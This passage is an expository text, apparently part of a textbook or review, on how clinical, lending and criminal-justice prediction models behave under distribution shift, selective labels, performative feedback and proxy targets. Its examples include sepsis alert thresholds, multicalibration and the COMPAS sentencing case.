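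No single threshold set by a national regulator would give all four systems the same sensitivity. At 37, Emory would still catch 60% of its cases, but Michigan, which needed a threshold of 14 to do so, would catch fewer. At 14, the other three systems would catch more than 60% but have more false alarms. A compromise at 25 would leave Michigan below 60% and the others above it. The size of each system's gap would depend on how many of its patients score between the national threshold and the one at which it catches 60%.

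Part of this spread comes from the tuning, since a score of 14 from Michigan's version may not mean the same as a 14 from Cleveland's. All four systems had tuned the model, so the study can't show how a common threshold would work with an untuned model. Equal sensitivity may not be the right aim either. Reaching 60% sensitivity meant flagging about 19% of patients at Michigan but 5% at MetroHealth, and a hospital short of nurses might accept more missed cases to get fewer alerts.

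### What counts as a correct prediction

Even at a single site, the result depends on what the researchers count. In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) ran the untuned second version on 31,951 hospital stays in the Boston area. They used a threshold of 25, which Epic recommends for a first evaluation, and scored the model in two ways.

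The first analysis counted each stay once. It used the highest score in the eight hours before sepsis began for patients who developed it, and the highest score of the entire stay for everyone else. The AUROC was 0.86. The second analysis used the highest score from the past two hours, at each hour of the stay, to predict whether sepsis would begin in the next eight. The AUROC was 0.62. There were six false alerts for every true one in the first analysis and 24 in the second.

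The first method makes the model look better than it is because it selects scores using knowledge of the outcome. If a patient's score is high on Monday and sepsis begins on Thursday, Monday's false alarm is left out of the calculation. Patients without sepsis also tended to go home within hours, so their scores had little time to rise. The second method is closer to what a nurse experiences, but its result depends on the length of the time windows. Another team got 0.84 with an eight-hour window and a locally trained model, so 0.62 doesn't hold for every use of this method.

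Many hospitals mute alerts for some hours after a false alarm. When Tuttle and colleagues imitated this with an eight-hour mute, the AUROC dropped to 0.53. Early false alarms are common in patients who later develop sepsis, so the mute silences later alerts that would have been correct.

Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) reported the higher figure in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*. They tested the second version on 198,494 encounters at Mass General Brigham, a group of nine hospitals, keeping the model and patients the same and changing only the definition of sepsis. The AUROC was 0.89 for Sepsis-3, 0.94 for the definition Medicare uses to grade hospitals, and 0.85 for one designed for public health surveillance. The number of cases ranged from 2,366 to 5,832 depending on the definition. The 0.09 spread in AUROC is almost as large as the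 gap between Michigan and MetroHealth, so two hospitals that use different definitions can't usefully compare their results.

The choice of patients has a similar effect. Two-thirds of the encounters were emergency department visits after which the patient went home. Few of these patients had sepsis, and a model can easily score someone with a sprained ankle lower than someone with sepsis. Among patients admitted through the emergency department, the AUROC was 0.75 instead of 0.89. For predictions over the next eight hours, it was 0.90 in the emergency department, 0.82 on the wards and 0.76 in intensive care, where nearly everyone is very ill. A hospital with many minor cases will therefore get a better AUROC from the same model, even if the model is no better at the hard decisions. This may explain part of MetroHealth's AUROC of 0.92, since half of its patients stayed about five hours or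 less.

### Predicting who will respond to treatment

Chekroud, Hawrilenko and colleagues (2024), in *Illusory generalizability of clinical prediction models*, found what looks like a more complete failure to generalize. They used data on 1,513 schizophrenia patients from five international trials of antipsychotic drugs to predict who would be in remission after four weeks. The trials measured symptoms on the same scale and collected similar data. Balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, was 0.72 on the patients used to fit the models, 0.60 on held-out patients from the same trial, and 0.54 on patients from other trials, where guessing gives 0.5. When models were trained on one trial and tested on another, only three of the 20 pairings did better than chance. Training on four trials and testing on the fifth also gave 0.54.

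Two-thirds of the fall from 0.72 to 0.54 occurred within the original trials, so that part was ordinary overfitting. Chekroud and colleagues suggest that the rest occurred because the patients differed too much, the trials did not record the right information, or outcomes depend on details of how each trial was run.

Hieronymus, Hieronymus and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Remission in Schizophrenia Using Machine Learning*, offer a simpler explanation: 217 predictors were too many for so few patients. They pooled patients from 18 trials and drew both the training and test cases from the pool, so differences between trials could not explain a poor score. With 33 predictors, the same type of model scored 0.58. Adding 184 columns of random numbers lowered the score to 0.54, the same as in the original study. A combination of five models trained on 4,384 patients reached 0.68 on three trials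 not used in its training.

This shows that useless predictors could have caused the original failure, though it doesn't prove that they did. Chekroud and colleagues' warning about tests within a single dataset still holds, but their results are weaker evidence that the relationship between predictors and treatment response differs between schizophrenia trials. In depression, *Generalizability of Treatment Outcome Prediction Across Antidepressant Treatment Trials in Depression* (Zhukovsky, Trivedi and colleagues, 2025) found that models using clinical data and brain scans carried over between an American and a Canadian trial, with AUROCs of 0.62 to 0.67 for predictions made before treatment. That is better than chance, but probably not good enough to choose a patient's drug.

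### Fairness at a new site

A model that performs equally well across groups in one hospital may not do so in another. *Maintaining fairness across distribution shift* (Schrouff, 2022) describes a model that was trained on patients of American clinics to identify skin conditions from photographs. Its performance differed by only about 1% between age groups in those clinics, but by 16% to 21% in Australian skin cancer clinics and a Colombian service. In these new settings, it still performed well on younger patients but did worse as patients' age increased.

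The same effect can occur in the lender's model even if how people repay doesn't change. The original model was wrong about 8% of salaried applicants and 28% of self-employed ones, or 12% overall. Suppose younger and older applicants had the same mix of jobs at home, but in a new region 60% of older applicants are self-employed, while the mix among younger applicants is unchanged. The error rate rises to 20% for older applicants and stays at 12% for younger ones, so a model that was fair by this measure now has a gap of eight percentage points.

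Correcting a model at the hospital where it was trained may not help elsewhere. Schrouff and colleagues also built a model to predict which patients would need a long stay in intensive care. It did better for some age groups than for others, so they adjusted its predictions until it met common standards of fairness. In cardiac units of the same hospital system, the adjustment made matters slightly worse. It had been fitted to patients in general intensive care, so it depended on the two conditions just as the model did. There are methods meant to ensure fairness in new places, but they assume that some part of the data stays fixed, such as how common each outcome is, and in both of these applications every part had changed.

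### The case for local validation

Wong and colleagues conclude from the four health systems that each hospital should test the model on its own patients before using it. In one such test, Dutta and colleagues ran the model silently in their hospitals for five and a half months, storing its scores without showing them to staff, and then compared the scores with what happened to the patients. A hospital can use this kind of test to set its own threshold and measure its own alert burden, neither of which it can work out from another hospital's AUROC.

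Testing a model once is not enough, because patients, laboratory routines and definitions change. Chekroud and colleagues recommend checking a model on later patients from the same population, which avoids moving it between sites. It is less clear how often to repeat the check. Dutta and colleagues saw no decline in performance, but their study lasted less than half a year.

Small hospitals may be unable to do this, because they have few cases and may have no one who can extract and analyse the records. Mass General Brigham trained its local version on about 250,000 encounters, far more than a small hospital sees in several years. Testing a finished model takes much less data, but still a lot for a small hospital. The group's two critical access hospitals (a US category for small, mostly rural hospitals) had 102 sepsis cases between them during the study, a rate of roughly 110 a year at each.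 At that rate, one of them would need about ten months to measure a sensitivity of 60% to within ten percentage points, and more than three years to measure it to within five, by which time the model or the patients may well have changed.

The objection is a good one against asking every hospital to train and test its own model from scratch, but it is weaker against local checks in general. A small hospital could estimate its positive predictive value to within about seven points by reading the charts of 100 flagged patients, although this would not show how many cases the model misses. To estimate that, similar hospitals could pool their records, or the vendor could be made to pay for the work. At Mass General Brigham, the AUROC was 0.89 at the critical access hospitals and 0.88 at the academic ones, but sepsis was four times as common at the academic hospitals. These results suggest that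 a small hospital might reasonably use evidence from its neighbours on how well the model ranks patients, but should count its own false alarms.

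## What happens when using a model changes the cases it meets?

When Mass General Brigham tested its sepsis model silently, nobody acted on the scores, so the model could not affect the patients. Once people act on a model's scores, their actions influence which outcomes are recorded and what happens to the people scored. This can violate both conditions even if nothing else changes.

### Outcomes that nobody observes

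The lender's test set, whose figures are again invented, came from years when it approved everyone. If it now refuses the 160 applicants in 1,000 whom its original model flags, it will learn what happens only to the other 840, of whom 30 default. The default rate in its records will be 3.6%, although the rate among all applicants is still 10%. The records will not show that 90 of the refused applicants would have repaid. The lender can no longer work out the model's sensitivity, specificity or positive predictive value from these records alone.

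In the selective labels problem, earlier decisions determine which cases have a recorded outcome. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of bail, where a court finds out whether a defendant would fail to return only if the judge releases that defendant. *Ground(less) Truth* (2023) points out that the problem also occurs in child welfare, where some outcomes are recorded only for cases that officials chose to investigate.

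How much harm this does depends on what the earlier decisions were based on. If the lender decides from the application form alone, the borrowers who gave any approved set of answers are still a fair sample of all applicants who gave those answers. The problem is then a lack of overlap, because there are no outcomes for the refused forms. The model has to extrapolate to them, and *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) warns that the result may well be wrong.

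Human loan officers cause a worse problem, because they may use information that isn't on the form. Suppose 100 applicants hand in identical forms, and half of them show the officer a letter from a permanent employer. Of the applicants with a letter, 5% would default, compared with 35% of the rest. If the officers lend only to people with a letter, the recorded default rate for this form will be 5%. A model trained on those records would approve all 100 applicants, and 20 of them would default. More records of the same kind would not correct the error.

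Lakkaraju and colleagues proposed a method called contraction, which uses the differences in leniency between decision-makers. Suppose applications go to officers at random. The most lenient officer approves 90 out of 100, and a stricter one approves 70, of which 8 default. The lender takes the lenient officer's 90 loans, whose outcomes it knows, and drops the 20 that the model scores as riskiest. If 5 of the remaining 70 defaulted, the model has done better than the strict officer at the same approval rate. But the lenient officer had already refused ten people, perhaps for reasons that aren't on the form, so the comparison tests the lenient officer and the model together.

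*Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D'Amour, 2025) describes the same difficulty at a company that made very small loans. Repayment records showed who was right when the model would have refused someone the loan officers had approved, but applicants the officers had refused got no loan and so had no record, even if the model would have approved them. Suppose the officers refused 200 of 1,000 applicants and the model would have approved 80 of those 200. All 80 might have repaid, or all might have defaulted, so these people alone could make the model's error rate anywhere from 8 points lower than the officers' to 8 points higher.

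A method by Ben-Michael and colleagues, which D'Amour explains, can narrow the range by using a randomised trial. Suppose applicants are assigned at random to officers with a strict or a permissive rulebook. Per 1,000 applicants, the strict officers make 655 loans that the model would also approve, of which 640 are repaid and 15 default. The permissive officers make 680 such loans, of which 620 are repaid and 60 default. Both groups are random samples of the same population, so every 1,000 applicants must include at least 640 people whom the model would approve and who would repay, and at least 60 whom it would approve and who would default. Together the two groups settle 700 outcomes, compared with 680 for the permissive group alone.

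Getting an exact answer takes stronger assumptions. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) can give only a range when decision-makers saw unrecorded information. It gives exact results if the recorded inputs account for who was selected and every kind of case had some chance of selection. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) describes another approach, which fills in a bad outcome for cases that many decision-makers consistently reject. This works if the decision-makers are right, but it would put any prejudice they share into the training data.

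### Patients who did well because of their treatment

A refused applicant leaves no outcome at all. A treated patient does leave one, but it is partly a result of the treatment. If a is a possible treatment and π(a|X) is the share of patients with record X who get it, then

$$P(Y\mid X)=\sum_a P(Y\mid X,a)\,\pi(a\mid X)$$

A model that predicts Y from X alone estimates P(Y|X), which depends on how doctors chose treatments when the data were collected. If doctors start choosing differently, P(Y|X) changes even if every treatment works as well as before. By the definitions used earlier, this can be concept shift, although the diseases are the same.

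*Reliable Decision Support using Counterfactual Models* (Schulam and Saria, 2017) discusses a model by Caruana and colleagues that was meant to find pneumonia patients who could safely go home. The model predicted that patients with asthma were less likely to die than others, because the hospital sent asthmatics with pneumonia straight to intensive care. Suppose, with invented figures, that 15% of asthmatics would die with ordinary care and 5% in intensive care, while 10% of other patients die with ordinary care. The death rates in the training data would then be 5% for asthmatics and 10% for other patients, even though asthmatics would be more likely to die if both groups received ordinary care. A hospital that relied on the model might send the asthmatics home.

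Schulam and Saria measured this dependence in a simulation. They generated patients whose health marker rose or fell over 24 hours and went up for two hours after each treatment. They trained the same kind of model on data from three treatment policies, A, B and C, then used each version to score the same test patients at the 12-hour point. The ordinary model's scores, on a scale from 0 to 1, differed by 0.083 on average between policies A and B. The rank correlation between those scores was 0.857, so about 7% of all pairs of patients were ranked in the opposite order. Between A and C, the correlation was 0.640, and 18% of pairs were reversed.

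They compared this with a counterfactual model, which estimates what would happen to each patient without further treatment. Its rankings of patients under policies A and B were almost the same, with a correlation of 0.998. But the method relies on assumptions that nobody can test on the data alone, including that nothing unrecorded influenced both the treatment decisions and the outcome. They designed policy C to break these assumptions. Under C, the model's correlation with A fell to 0.562, lower than the ordinary model's, although its AUROC was still slightly better (0.829 against 0.806).

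Training only on untreated patients doesn't solve the problem either, because doctors had reasons for leaving those patients untreated, so the labels would again be selective. The simulation shows that treatment habits can affect a risk ranking, but a hospital can't use it to work out how large the effect is in its own records.

### Predictions that come true because people act on them

*When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical hospital that wants to give radiotherapy to fewer patients with end-stage cancer because of its side effects. The hospital decides to treat only the patients predicted by a model to live longest. The model uses tumour growth rate, and patients with fast-growing tumours die sooner. But fast-growing tumours also respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital withdraws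 the treatment from the patients it helps.

Suppose 100 patients have slow-growing tumours and 100 have fast-growing ones. When the hospital treated everyone, 60 of the slow group and 40 of the fast group were alive after six months. Under the new policy, 60 of the slow group still survive, but only 20 of the fast group do. Twenty more patients have died, yet the model's AUROC has risen from 0.60 to 0.71 because survival now differs more between the two groups.

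After deployment, AUROC can also rise when care improves and fall when care worsens. Van Amsterdam and colleagues worked out when each happens for a model with a single yes-or-no input and a hospital that previously treated either everyone or no one. The results below assume that the treatment helps every kind of patient.

| Treated before | Treated now | Patients do | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | Only those with a good outlook | Worse | Rises |
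| No one | Only those with a good outlook | Better | Rises |
| Everyone | Only those at high risk | Worse | Falls |
| No one | Only those at high risk | Better | Falls |

A hospital that watches only the AUROC could therefore keep a harmful policy or abandon a good one. Calibration behaves differently. If μ(x) is the observed rate of the outcome among patients of kind x, and π(x) is the share of them who are treated, then

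$$\mu_{\text{new}}(x)-\mu_{\text{old}}(x)=\big[\pi_{\text{new}}(x)-\pi_{\text{old}}(x)\big]\times\big[\text{effect of treatment on }x\big]$$

If a model is calibrated for each kind of patient both before and after deployment, the left-hand side is zero, so either the treatment decisions haven't changed or the treatment makes no difference. Van Amsterdam and colleagues conclude that such a model was useless for deciding on treatment. In the radiotherapy example, the model predicted 40% survival for the fast group and only 20% survived. That poor calibration would have been a warning, but a model that led doctors to save lives would also be miscalibrated.

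Retraining can make matters worse. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical hospital that offers ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body, only to patients whose predicted chance of survival is at least 10%. The model predicts 9% for people with severe lung failure after a stem-cell transplant, so they don't get ECMO and they die. After retraining on these deaths, the model predicts 0% for the next such patients. If ECMO improves in the meantime, the hospital won't find out that it could now save such patients.

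Some of these patients might have died even with ECMO. *The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine* counts these cases as self-fulfilling too, because the prediction still affected how they died. The hospital's records look the same whether or not ECMO would have saved the patient, so doctors can't use them to learn whether the prediction was right.

A prediction can also lead doctors to prevent the predicted outcome. In another of Balcarcel and colleagues' examples, a model predicts that a patient with sepsis will have dangerously low blood pressure within six hours. Doctors give fluids and hydrocortisone, and the patient's blood pressure doesn't fall to that level. The model now seems to overestimate the risk. If the hospital retrains it on these records without accounting for the treatment, it will rate similar patients as safe, and doctors who trust it may no longer treat them early.

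### Where repeated retraining leads

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, put such feedback into a general form. The usual theory assumes one fixed distribution of cases. They replace it with D(θ), the distribution of inputs and outcomes that results when people use the model with parameters θ. A prediction that influences its own target is called performative, and the performative risk is the model's average loss on the cases that its own use produces:

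$$PR(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{Z\sim D(\theta)}\,L(Z;\theta)$$

Retraining fits the next model to the cases that the current one produced. A model is stable if this returns the same model:

$$\theta_{\text{stable}}=\arg\min_{\theta}\;\mathbb{E}_{Z\sim D(\theta_{\text{stable}})}\,L(Z;\theta)$$

A bank that charges a higher interest rate to people it considers risky makes their loans harder to repay. Suppose that for one group of borrowers, the default rate in per cent is 10 plus half the rate the bank predicts. The bank first predicts 10%, and 15% default. It retrains the model and predicts 15%, and 17.5% default. With further retraining, both the prediction and the default rate approach 20%, where retraining changes nothing because 10 + 20/2 = 20.

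Retraining does not always settle down like this. Perdomo and colleagues prove that it does if

$$\varepsilon<\frac{\gamma}{\beta}$$

Here ε is the sensitivity of the distribution, the most it can move for each unit of change in the model. The loss must curve upward by at least γ around its minimum, and β limits how fast its slope can change with the model or the data. Each round of retraining multiplies the distance to the stable point by at most εβ/γ. For the squared error in the lender's example, β and γ are both 2, so the condition becomes ε < 1. Since ε is ½, the distance halves each round, from 10 points to 5 to 2.5.

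After seven rounds, the lender's prediction is within 0.1 percentage points of 20%. But the lender has to wait a year for each round of outcomes, and the theory assumes that the same model always produces the same distribution. The economy will probably change over seven years, and the same model could then produce a different distribution.

If the default rate were instead 10 percentage points plus 1.5 times the prediction, retraining would raise the predictions from 10% to 25%, 47.5% and 81%, and then to the maximum of 100%. Retraining can also make predictions alternate forever. In an extreme version of the blood-pressure example, every patient who gets a warning recovers and every patient without one collapses. Each retraining then switches the model between predicting collapse for nobody and predicting it for everybody.

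The people being scored can cause feedback too. Perdomo and colleagues used real credit data to build a simulation in which applicants adjust entries such as their number of open credit lines to get a better score. Their age and whether they default stay the same. Applicants with a given set of entries are therefore riskier on average than before, even though no individual has become more likely to default.

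### Stable but not good

At the stable point, the lender predicts a 20% default rate and 20% of the borrowers default, so its model looks perfectly calibrated. But if it had priced the loans as though nobody would default, only 10% would have defaulted. Half of the defaults come from the prices it set based on its predictions.

Another model can have a lower average squared error than the stable one. If a default counts as 1 and repayment as 0, the stable model's error is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16. A model that predicted 0% for everyone would be wrong about the default rate, but its error would be only 0.10 because fewer people would default.

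Nor is the model with the lowest performative risk always one that people should want. In an example from Perdomo and colleagues, a coin's chance of landing heads is ½ + μx + εθx, where x is either 1 or −1, and the model predicts ½ + θx. The stable and the best values of θ are

$$\theta_{\text{stable}}=\frac{\mu}{1-\varepsilon},\qquad \theta_{\text{best}}=\frac{\mu}{1-2\varepsilon}$$

If μ and ε are both 0.2 and x is 1, the stable model predicts 75% heads and is right. The best model predicts 83%, but the true figure when it is used is 77%. Its exaggeration makes the coin more lopsided and so easier to predict, which reduces the error by more than the exaggeration adds. A company that minimised this kind of error on its customers would have a reason to make them more predictable, whether or not that was good for them.

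The gap between a stable model and the best one can't exceed 2Lε/γ, where L limits how fast the loss can change from one case to another. This limit is small when predictions have little influence, but for the lender's borrowers it is 50 percentage points, and the actual gap is 20. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) gives an example in which the condition for convergence holds but retraining arrives at the model with the highest performative risk. *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction* (Khorsandi, Gupta and Mofakhami, 2024) shows that retraining on data from earlier rounds as well as the latest one reaches a stable point in a wider range of problems. Using the earlier data does not lower the performative risk at that point.

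### Predictions and interventions

If acting on a prediction changes the outcome, accuracy alone can't show whether a model does any good. Liu, Raji and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems*, argue that introducing a predictive system into a court, hospital or school is a change of policy and should be judged as one, by comparing what happens to people with and without the system. Decisions made without it are rarely random, and may rest on a judge's discretion or a housing office's list of priority groups.

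The evidence that predictions help students is mixed. In a six-year randomised trial at Georgia State University, an advising programme that used student data raised the graduation rate by 7 percentage points. An observational study of Wisconsin's system for identifying likely school dropouts found little or no effect. The Georgia State trial tested the whole programme, so it doesn't show how much of the gain came from the predictions and how much from the advisers.

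Estimating effects instead of risks is not enough either, because a model's benefit depends on what people do with it, which no test set measures. In a large pilot study that Liu, Raji and colleagues describe, a tool recommended the employment programme it estimated would help each jobseeker most. Researchers chose at random which caseworkers could use the tool, and those caseworkers largely ignored its recommendations.

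Van Amsterdam and colleagues consider the best test to be a cluster-randomised trial, in which researchers give the model to some doctors or hospitals but not others and compare how their patients fare. Balcarcel and colleagues also recommend such trials, but point out that they can be expensive, unethical, or so slow that the model is out of date when the results arrive. As an alternative, they suggest models that predict the outcome under a specified treatment. Ideally, these models use data from randomised trials. With ordinary records, they rely on assumptions like those that failed under Schulam and Saria's policy C.

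Prediction is worth keeping as a separate task. Predictions don't affect some outcomes, such as rain, so a person deciding whether to take an umbrella needs only an accurate forecast. Balcarcel and colleagues accept that causal methods may be unnecessary for a model that only estimates risk and doesn't influence treatment. Predictions are also easier to check than treatment effects, because the lender can compare a forecast with what happened, but nobody can observe the same patient both with and without treatment. If a trial finds no benefit, the hospital will want to know whether the model was inaccurate or the staff ignored it, which requires a separate measure of accuracy.

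The case for judging a system as an intervention is therefore strongest when the decision changes the outcome the model predicts. Refusing a loan doesn't change the chance that the applicant would have repaid it. A lender that offers one standard loan can use a plain prediction of default on that loan, provided it accounts for the selective labels. If it also uses the score to set the interest rate, it needs to know how likely each applicant is to default at each rate. It can estimate this from past loans only if it charged similar people different rates for reasons unrelated to their risk.

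## When can a model built for one decision be used for another?

A lender with a model that predicts loan default could also use its scores to set credit limits, choose which customers to call before they fall behind, or advise a landlord on which tenants to avoid. A new decision can differ from the old one in five ways: the people it concerns, the target (the recorded quantity that the model predicts), the information available when it is made, the action that follows, and how much harm false positives and false negatives do.

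A new group of people may have a different mix of cases, which breaks statistical regularity. Contextual regularity breaks if the target changes or if information the model needs is missing, as when a model that relies on customers' payment history with the lender has to score new customers. A new action can also change the outcomes. For example, charging a higher interest rate can cause defaults. If only the costs change, both kinds of regularity still hold.

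### When only the costs change

Let p be the probability that a case is a true one, c_FN the cost of missing a true case, and c_FP the cost of a false alarm, and count correct decisions as free. Leaving a case alone then costs p × c_FN on average, and flagging it costs (1 − p) × c_FP. Flagging is cheaper when

$$p>\frac{c_{FP}}{c_{FP}+c_{FN}}$$

If a missed case and a false alarm are equally harmful, the threshold for acting is a predicted probability of 50%. If a missed case is nine times as harmful as a false alarm, the threshold falls to 10%, and the model can stay the same.

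The lender's original threshold of 20% is right if a missed default costs four times as much as refusing a good customer. Per 1,000 applicants, that threshold led to 30 missed defaults and 90 false alarms, while a threshold of 10% led to 15 and 198. These figures are still invented. If refusing one good customer costs 1 unit, the total costs are as follows.

| Cost of a missed default | Total at 20% threshold | Total at 10% threshold |
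|---|---|---|
| 4 | 210 | 258 |
| 9 | 360 | 333 |

The formula treats each score as a true probability, so it needs a calibrated model.

### One predictor for many losses

Calibration isn't always enough to make a model reliable for a new decision. *Omnipredictors* (Gopalan, Kalai and colleagues, 2021) discusses a model that predicts whether someone has an infectious disease. One user wants to decide whether the person can go for a stroll, and another whether the person can work in a nursing home. Anyone who knew P(Y|X), the true probability of infection given the person's data, could answer both questions, but in general nobody can learn it from a sample. Developers therefore settle for a simpler rule, and the best simple rule for one decision may be wrong for another in which each kind of error does a different amount of harm.

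One of the paper's examples can be adapted to loans. Suppose an applicant's true chance of default is their debts divided by the sum of their debts and income. When both kinds of mistake cost the same, the lender should flag anyone who owes more than they earn, and the score "debts minus income" identifies these applicants perfectly. But an applicant who owes $1,000 and earns $4,000 has a true risk of 20% and a score of −3,000, while one who owes $5,000 and earns $10,000 has a true risk of 33% and a score of −5,000. The score therefore ranks the safer applicant as riskier. If the costs change and the risk threshold becomes 25%, the lender should flag only the second applicant, and no cut-off on this score will do that. Recalibration doesn't help, because it changes the probability attached to each score without reversing the order.

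An omnipredictor is a single predictor f that avoids this problem for a whole family of losses. For each loss ℓ there is a fixed formula k_ℓ, such as the threshold rule above, that turns the prediction into an action. The result must be almost as good as the best rule c in some comparison class C:

$$\mathbb{E}\,\ell\big(Y,k_\ell(f(X))\big)\le \min_{c\in C}\mathbb{E}\,\ell\big(Y,c(X)\big)+\varepsilon$$

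Gopalan and colleagues obtain one through multicalibration, an idea from research on fairness. A multicalibrated predictor is calibrated overall and within each of many groups, which may overlap. Suppose 400 loan applicants each have a score of 20%, and 80 of them default. The score is calibrated overall, but 45 of the 300 salaried applicants default (15%), as do 35 of the 100 self-employed ones (35%). If a missed default costs 3 and a false alarm costs 1, the threshold for refusal is 25%, so the lender approves all 400 at a cost of 240. Refusing everyone who is self-employed would cost only 200. A multicalibrated model would score the two groups at 15% and 35%, so the lender would approve the salaried applicants and refuse the self-employed ones.

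The theorem requires losses that are convex and don't change too sharply. Convex means that the loss from an action halfway between two others is never more than the average of their losses. The guarantee applies when the model is compared with the rules in C or weighted sums of them, but it can fail when the comparison is with cut-offs applied to those rules. The developer also needs an algorithm that can find a rule slightly better than chance whenever C contains a good one.

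The amount of data needed is reasonable for a large lender. Noarov and Roth (2026) report in *Optimal Deterministic Multicalibration and Omniprediction* that an error of at most ε takes about 1/ε³ cases for multicalibration and 1/ε² for omniprediction. Ignoring constants and logarithms, that is 8,000 and 400 cases for an error of five percentage points. Before their paper, the multicalibration methods that needed only about 1/ε³ cases used random numbers when making predictions, so two identical applicants could get different scores. The best known method that avoided this needed about 1/ε⁶ cases, or 64 million. Noarov and Roth achieve 1/ε³ with a predictor that always gives the same answer to the same input.

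These results assume that future cases come from the same distribution as the training data. They also apply only to the outcome the model was trained to predict. An omnipredictor for loan default can serve a lender whose costs change, but the results don't guarantee that it will be useful for decisions about unpaid rent.

### One predictor for many populations

Multicalibration also helps when the mix of people changes. If salaried and self-employed applicants become equally common among the 400, the true default rate rises to 25%. The model that gives everyone 20% is now wrong on average, while the one that gives 15% and 35% is still right, and its developer didn't need to know the new mix in advance. Kim, Kern and colleagues (2022), in *Universal adaptability*, generalise this. With w(x) as the importance weight used earlier, the ratio of a case's frequency in the new population to its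 frequency in the old one,

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{new}}\big[Y-f(X)\big]=\mathbb{E}_{\text{old}}\big[w(X)\,(Y-f(X))\big]$$

If w is among the functions for which the developer multicalibrated the model, the right-hand side is close to zero, and so is the average error in the new population.

According to *HappyMap* (2023), this guarantee requires that P(Y|X) be the same in both populations and that the weights belong to the class the developer chose beforehand. *Multi-CATE* (2024) therefore claims small bias only within "a broad class of unknown shifts". The method seems to work well within those limits. *Multicalibration Boosting* (2026) cites tests in which multicalibrated predictors did as well as the usual reweighting methods, and often better, both overall and for subgroups.

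The guarantee applies to averages, so it is more useful to a statistician estimating a region's default rate than to a lender judging one applicant. The first assumption is the harder one to meet. In the census tasks described earlier, most of the accuracy lost between places came from changes in P(Y|X).

### When the target is not the aim

Sometimes a model predicts something other than what the user cares about. *Ground(less) Truth* uses Y* for the outcome of interest and Y for its recorded proxy. For example, loan default (Y) is a proxy for creditworthiness (Y*), re-arrest for reoffending, and supervisors' reviews for job performance.

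The best-known case comes from American health care, where hospitals and insurers use software to identify patients with complex needs who should get extra help. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied one widely used program in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*. It predicted how much each patient's care would cost, and its users treated the result as a measure of need. But because of unequal access to care, less money is spent on Black patients than on equally ill White patients, so Black patients were considerably sicker than White patients with the same score. Black patients made up 17.7% of those who qualified for extra help, and the researchers estimated that removing the disparity would raise this to 46.5%.

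More accurate predictions would not have solved the problem. If two patients are equally ill but one can't get time off work to see a doctor, a perfect forecast of costs will rank that patient lower. Multicalibration wouldn't help either, because it would calibrate the forecasts to each group's costs, not its medical need. Cost is the correct target for an insurer planning next year's budget, so the same model, with the same accuracy, can suit that decision and be unfit for choosing whom to help. Replacing cost with a count of diagnosed illnesses should bring the target closer to need, though patients who rarely see a doctor will also have fewer diagnoses on record.

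Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023), in *Against Predictive Optimization*, list other tools with a gap between the aim and the target.

| Tool | Aim | What it predicts | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allegheny Family Screening Tool | Find child maltreatment | Foster placement or repeated referrals within two years | Whether to investigate a family |
| Navigate | Find likely dropouts | Varies by school, e.g. graduation within four years | Whether to offer a student help |
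| Upstart | Judge creditworthiness | Repayment or future salary | Whether to lend, and at what rate |
| Velogica | Judge life insurance risk | Death or a lapsed policy | Whether to insure, and at what price |

Two colleges that use Navigate may be using it to answer different questions. An insurer that prices policies with Velogica may charge someone more because they seem likely to stop paying premiums, which most people wouldn't consider a risk to life.

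### From bail to sentencing

A judge decides whether to release a defendant before trial and, if the defendant is convicted, what sentence to impose. A parole board may later decide when to release that person. COMPAS, a commercial risk tool, has been used at more than one of these stages. Wang, Kapoor and colleagues discuss it as a bail tool that predicts whether a defendant will be re-arrested within two years or fail to appear in court.

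A Wisconsin judge who had a COMPAS report rating Eric Loomis a high risk sentenced him to six years in prison. The Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld the sentence in *State v. Loomis* (2016), although it acknowledged that COMPAS was not developed for sentencing and had not yet been validated on Wisconsin's population. The court required written warnings about the scores and told judges not to use them to decide whether someone goes to prison or for how long.

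Bail and sentencing are very different decisions. People being sentenced have been convicted, not just accused. A bail judge needs to know what a defendant might do in the coming months, but someone sentenced to six years will be released much later, when they are older. The sentencing judge would also need to know how two years in prison, compared with six, would affect the chance of another crime, which a risk score doesn't show. The consequences of a mistake also differ. If a prison service uses the score to assign treatment, a score that is too high wastes a place on a course, but at sentencing it could add years to someone's prison term.

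The court's compromise is hard to apply. It allowed judges to use a low score as a reason to keep an offender out of prison, but that is still a decision about whether someone goes to prison. One argument for the compromise is that judges have always guessed at the risk of reoffending, and a tested score may be better than a guess. But the score's accuracy at bail doesn't show that it is better than a judge's guess at sentencing, which would have to be shown separately.

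A bail tool can also fail when it is used for the bail decisions it was built for. The Public Safety Assessment draws on 1.5 million cases from 300 American jurisdictions. In some of the places that use it, violent reoffending is less than a tenth as common as in that data. If the difference is a pure label shift, a score that meant a 10% risk in the training data means about a 1% risk in those places. According to Wang, Kapoor and colleagues, courts detained too many people as a result.

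Reforms can also make a tool's predictions wrong within one court. John Logan Koepke and David Robinson argued in 2018 that bail tools trained on data from before a reform make "zombie predictions", because they describe a system that no longer exists. For example, text-message reminders might cut the share of defendants with a certain record who miss their court dates from 20% to 12%. If the tool still predicts 20%, a judge who detains anyone with a risk above 15% will continue to detain these defendants. The court's records won't show the mistake, because people in jail have no chance to miss a court date.

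Reminders probably don't help everyone equally, because a reminder is useful to someone who forgets and not to someone who intends to flee. A court therefore can't count on correcting the predictions by lowering them all. If the old data don't distinguish between these two kinds of people, the ranking will be out of date as well.

### One prediction, opposite policies

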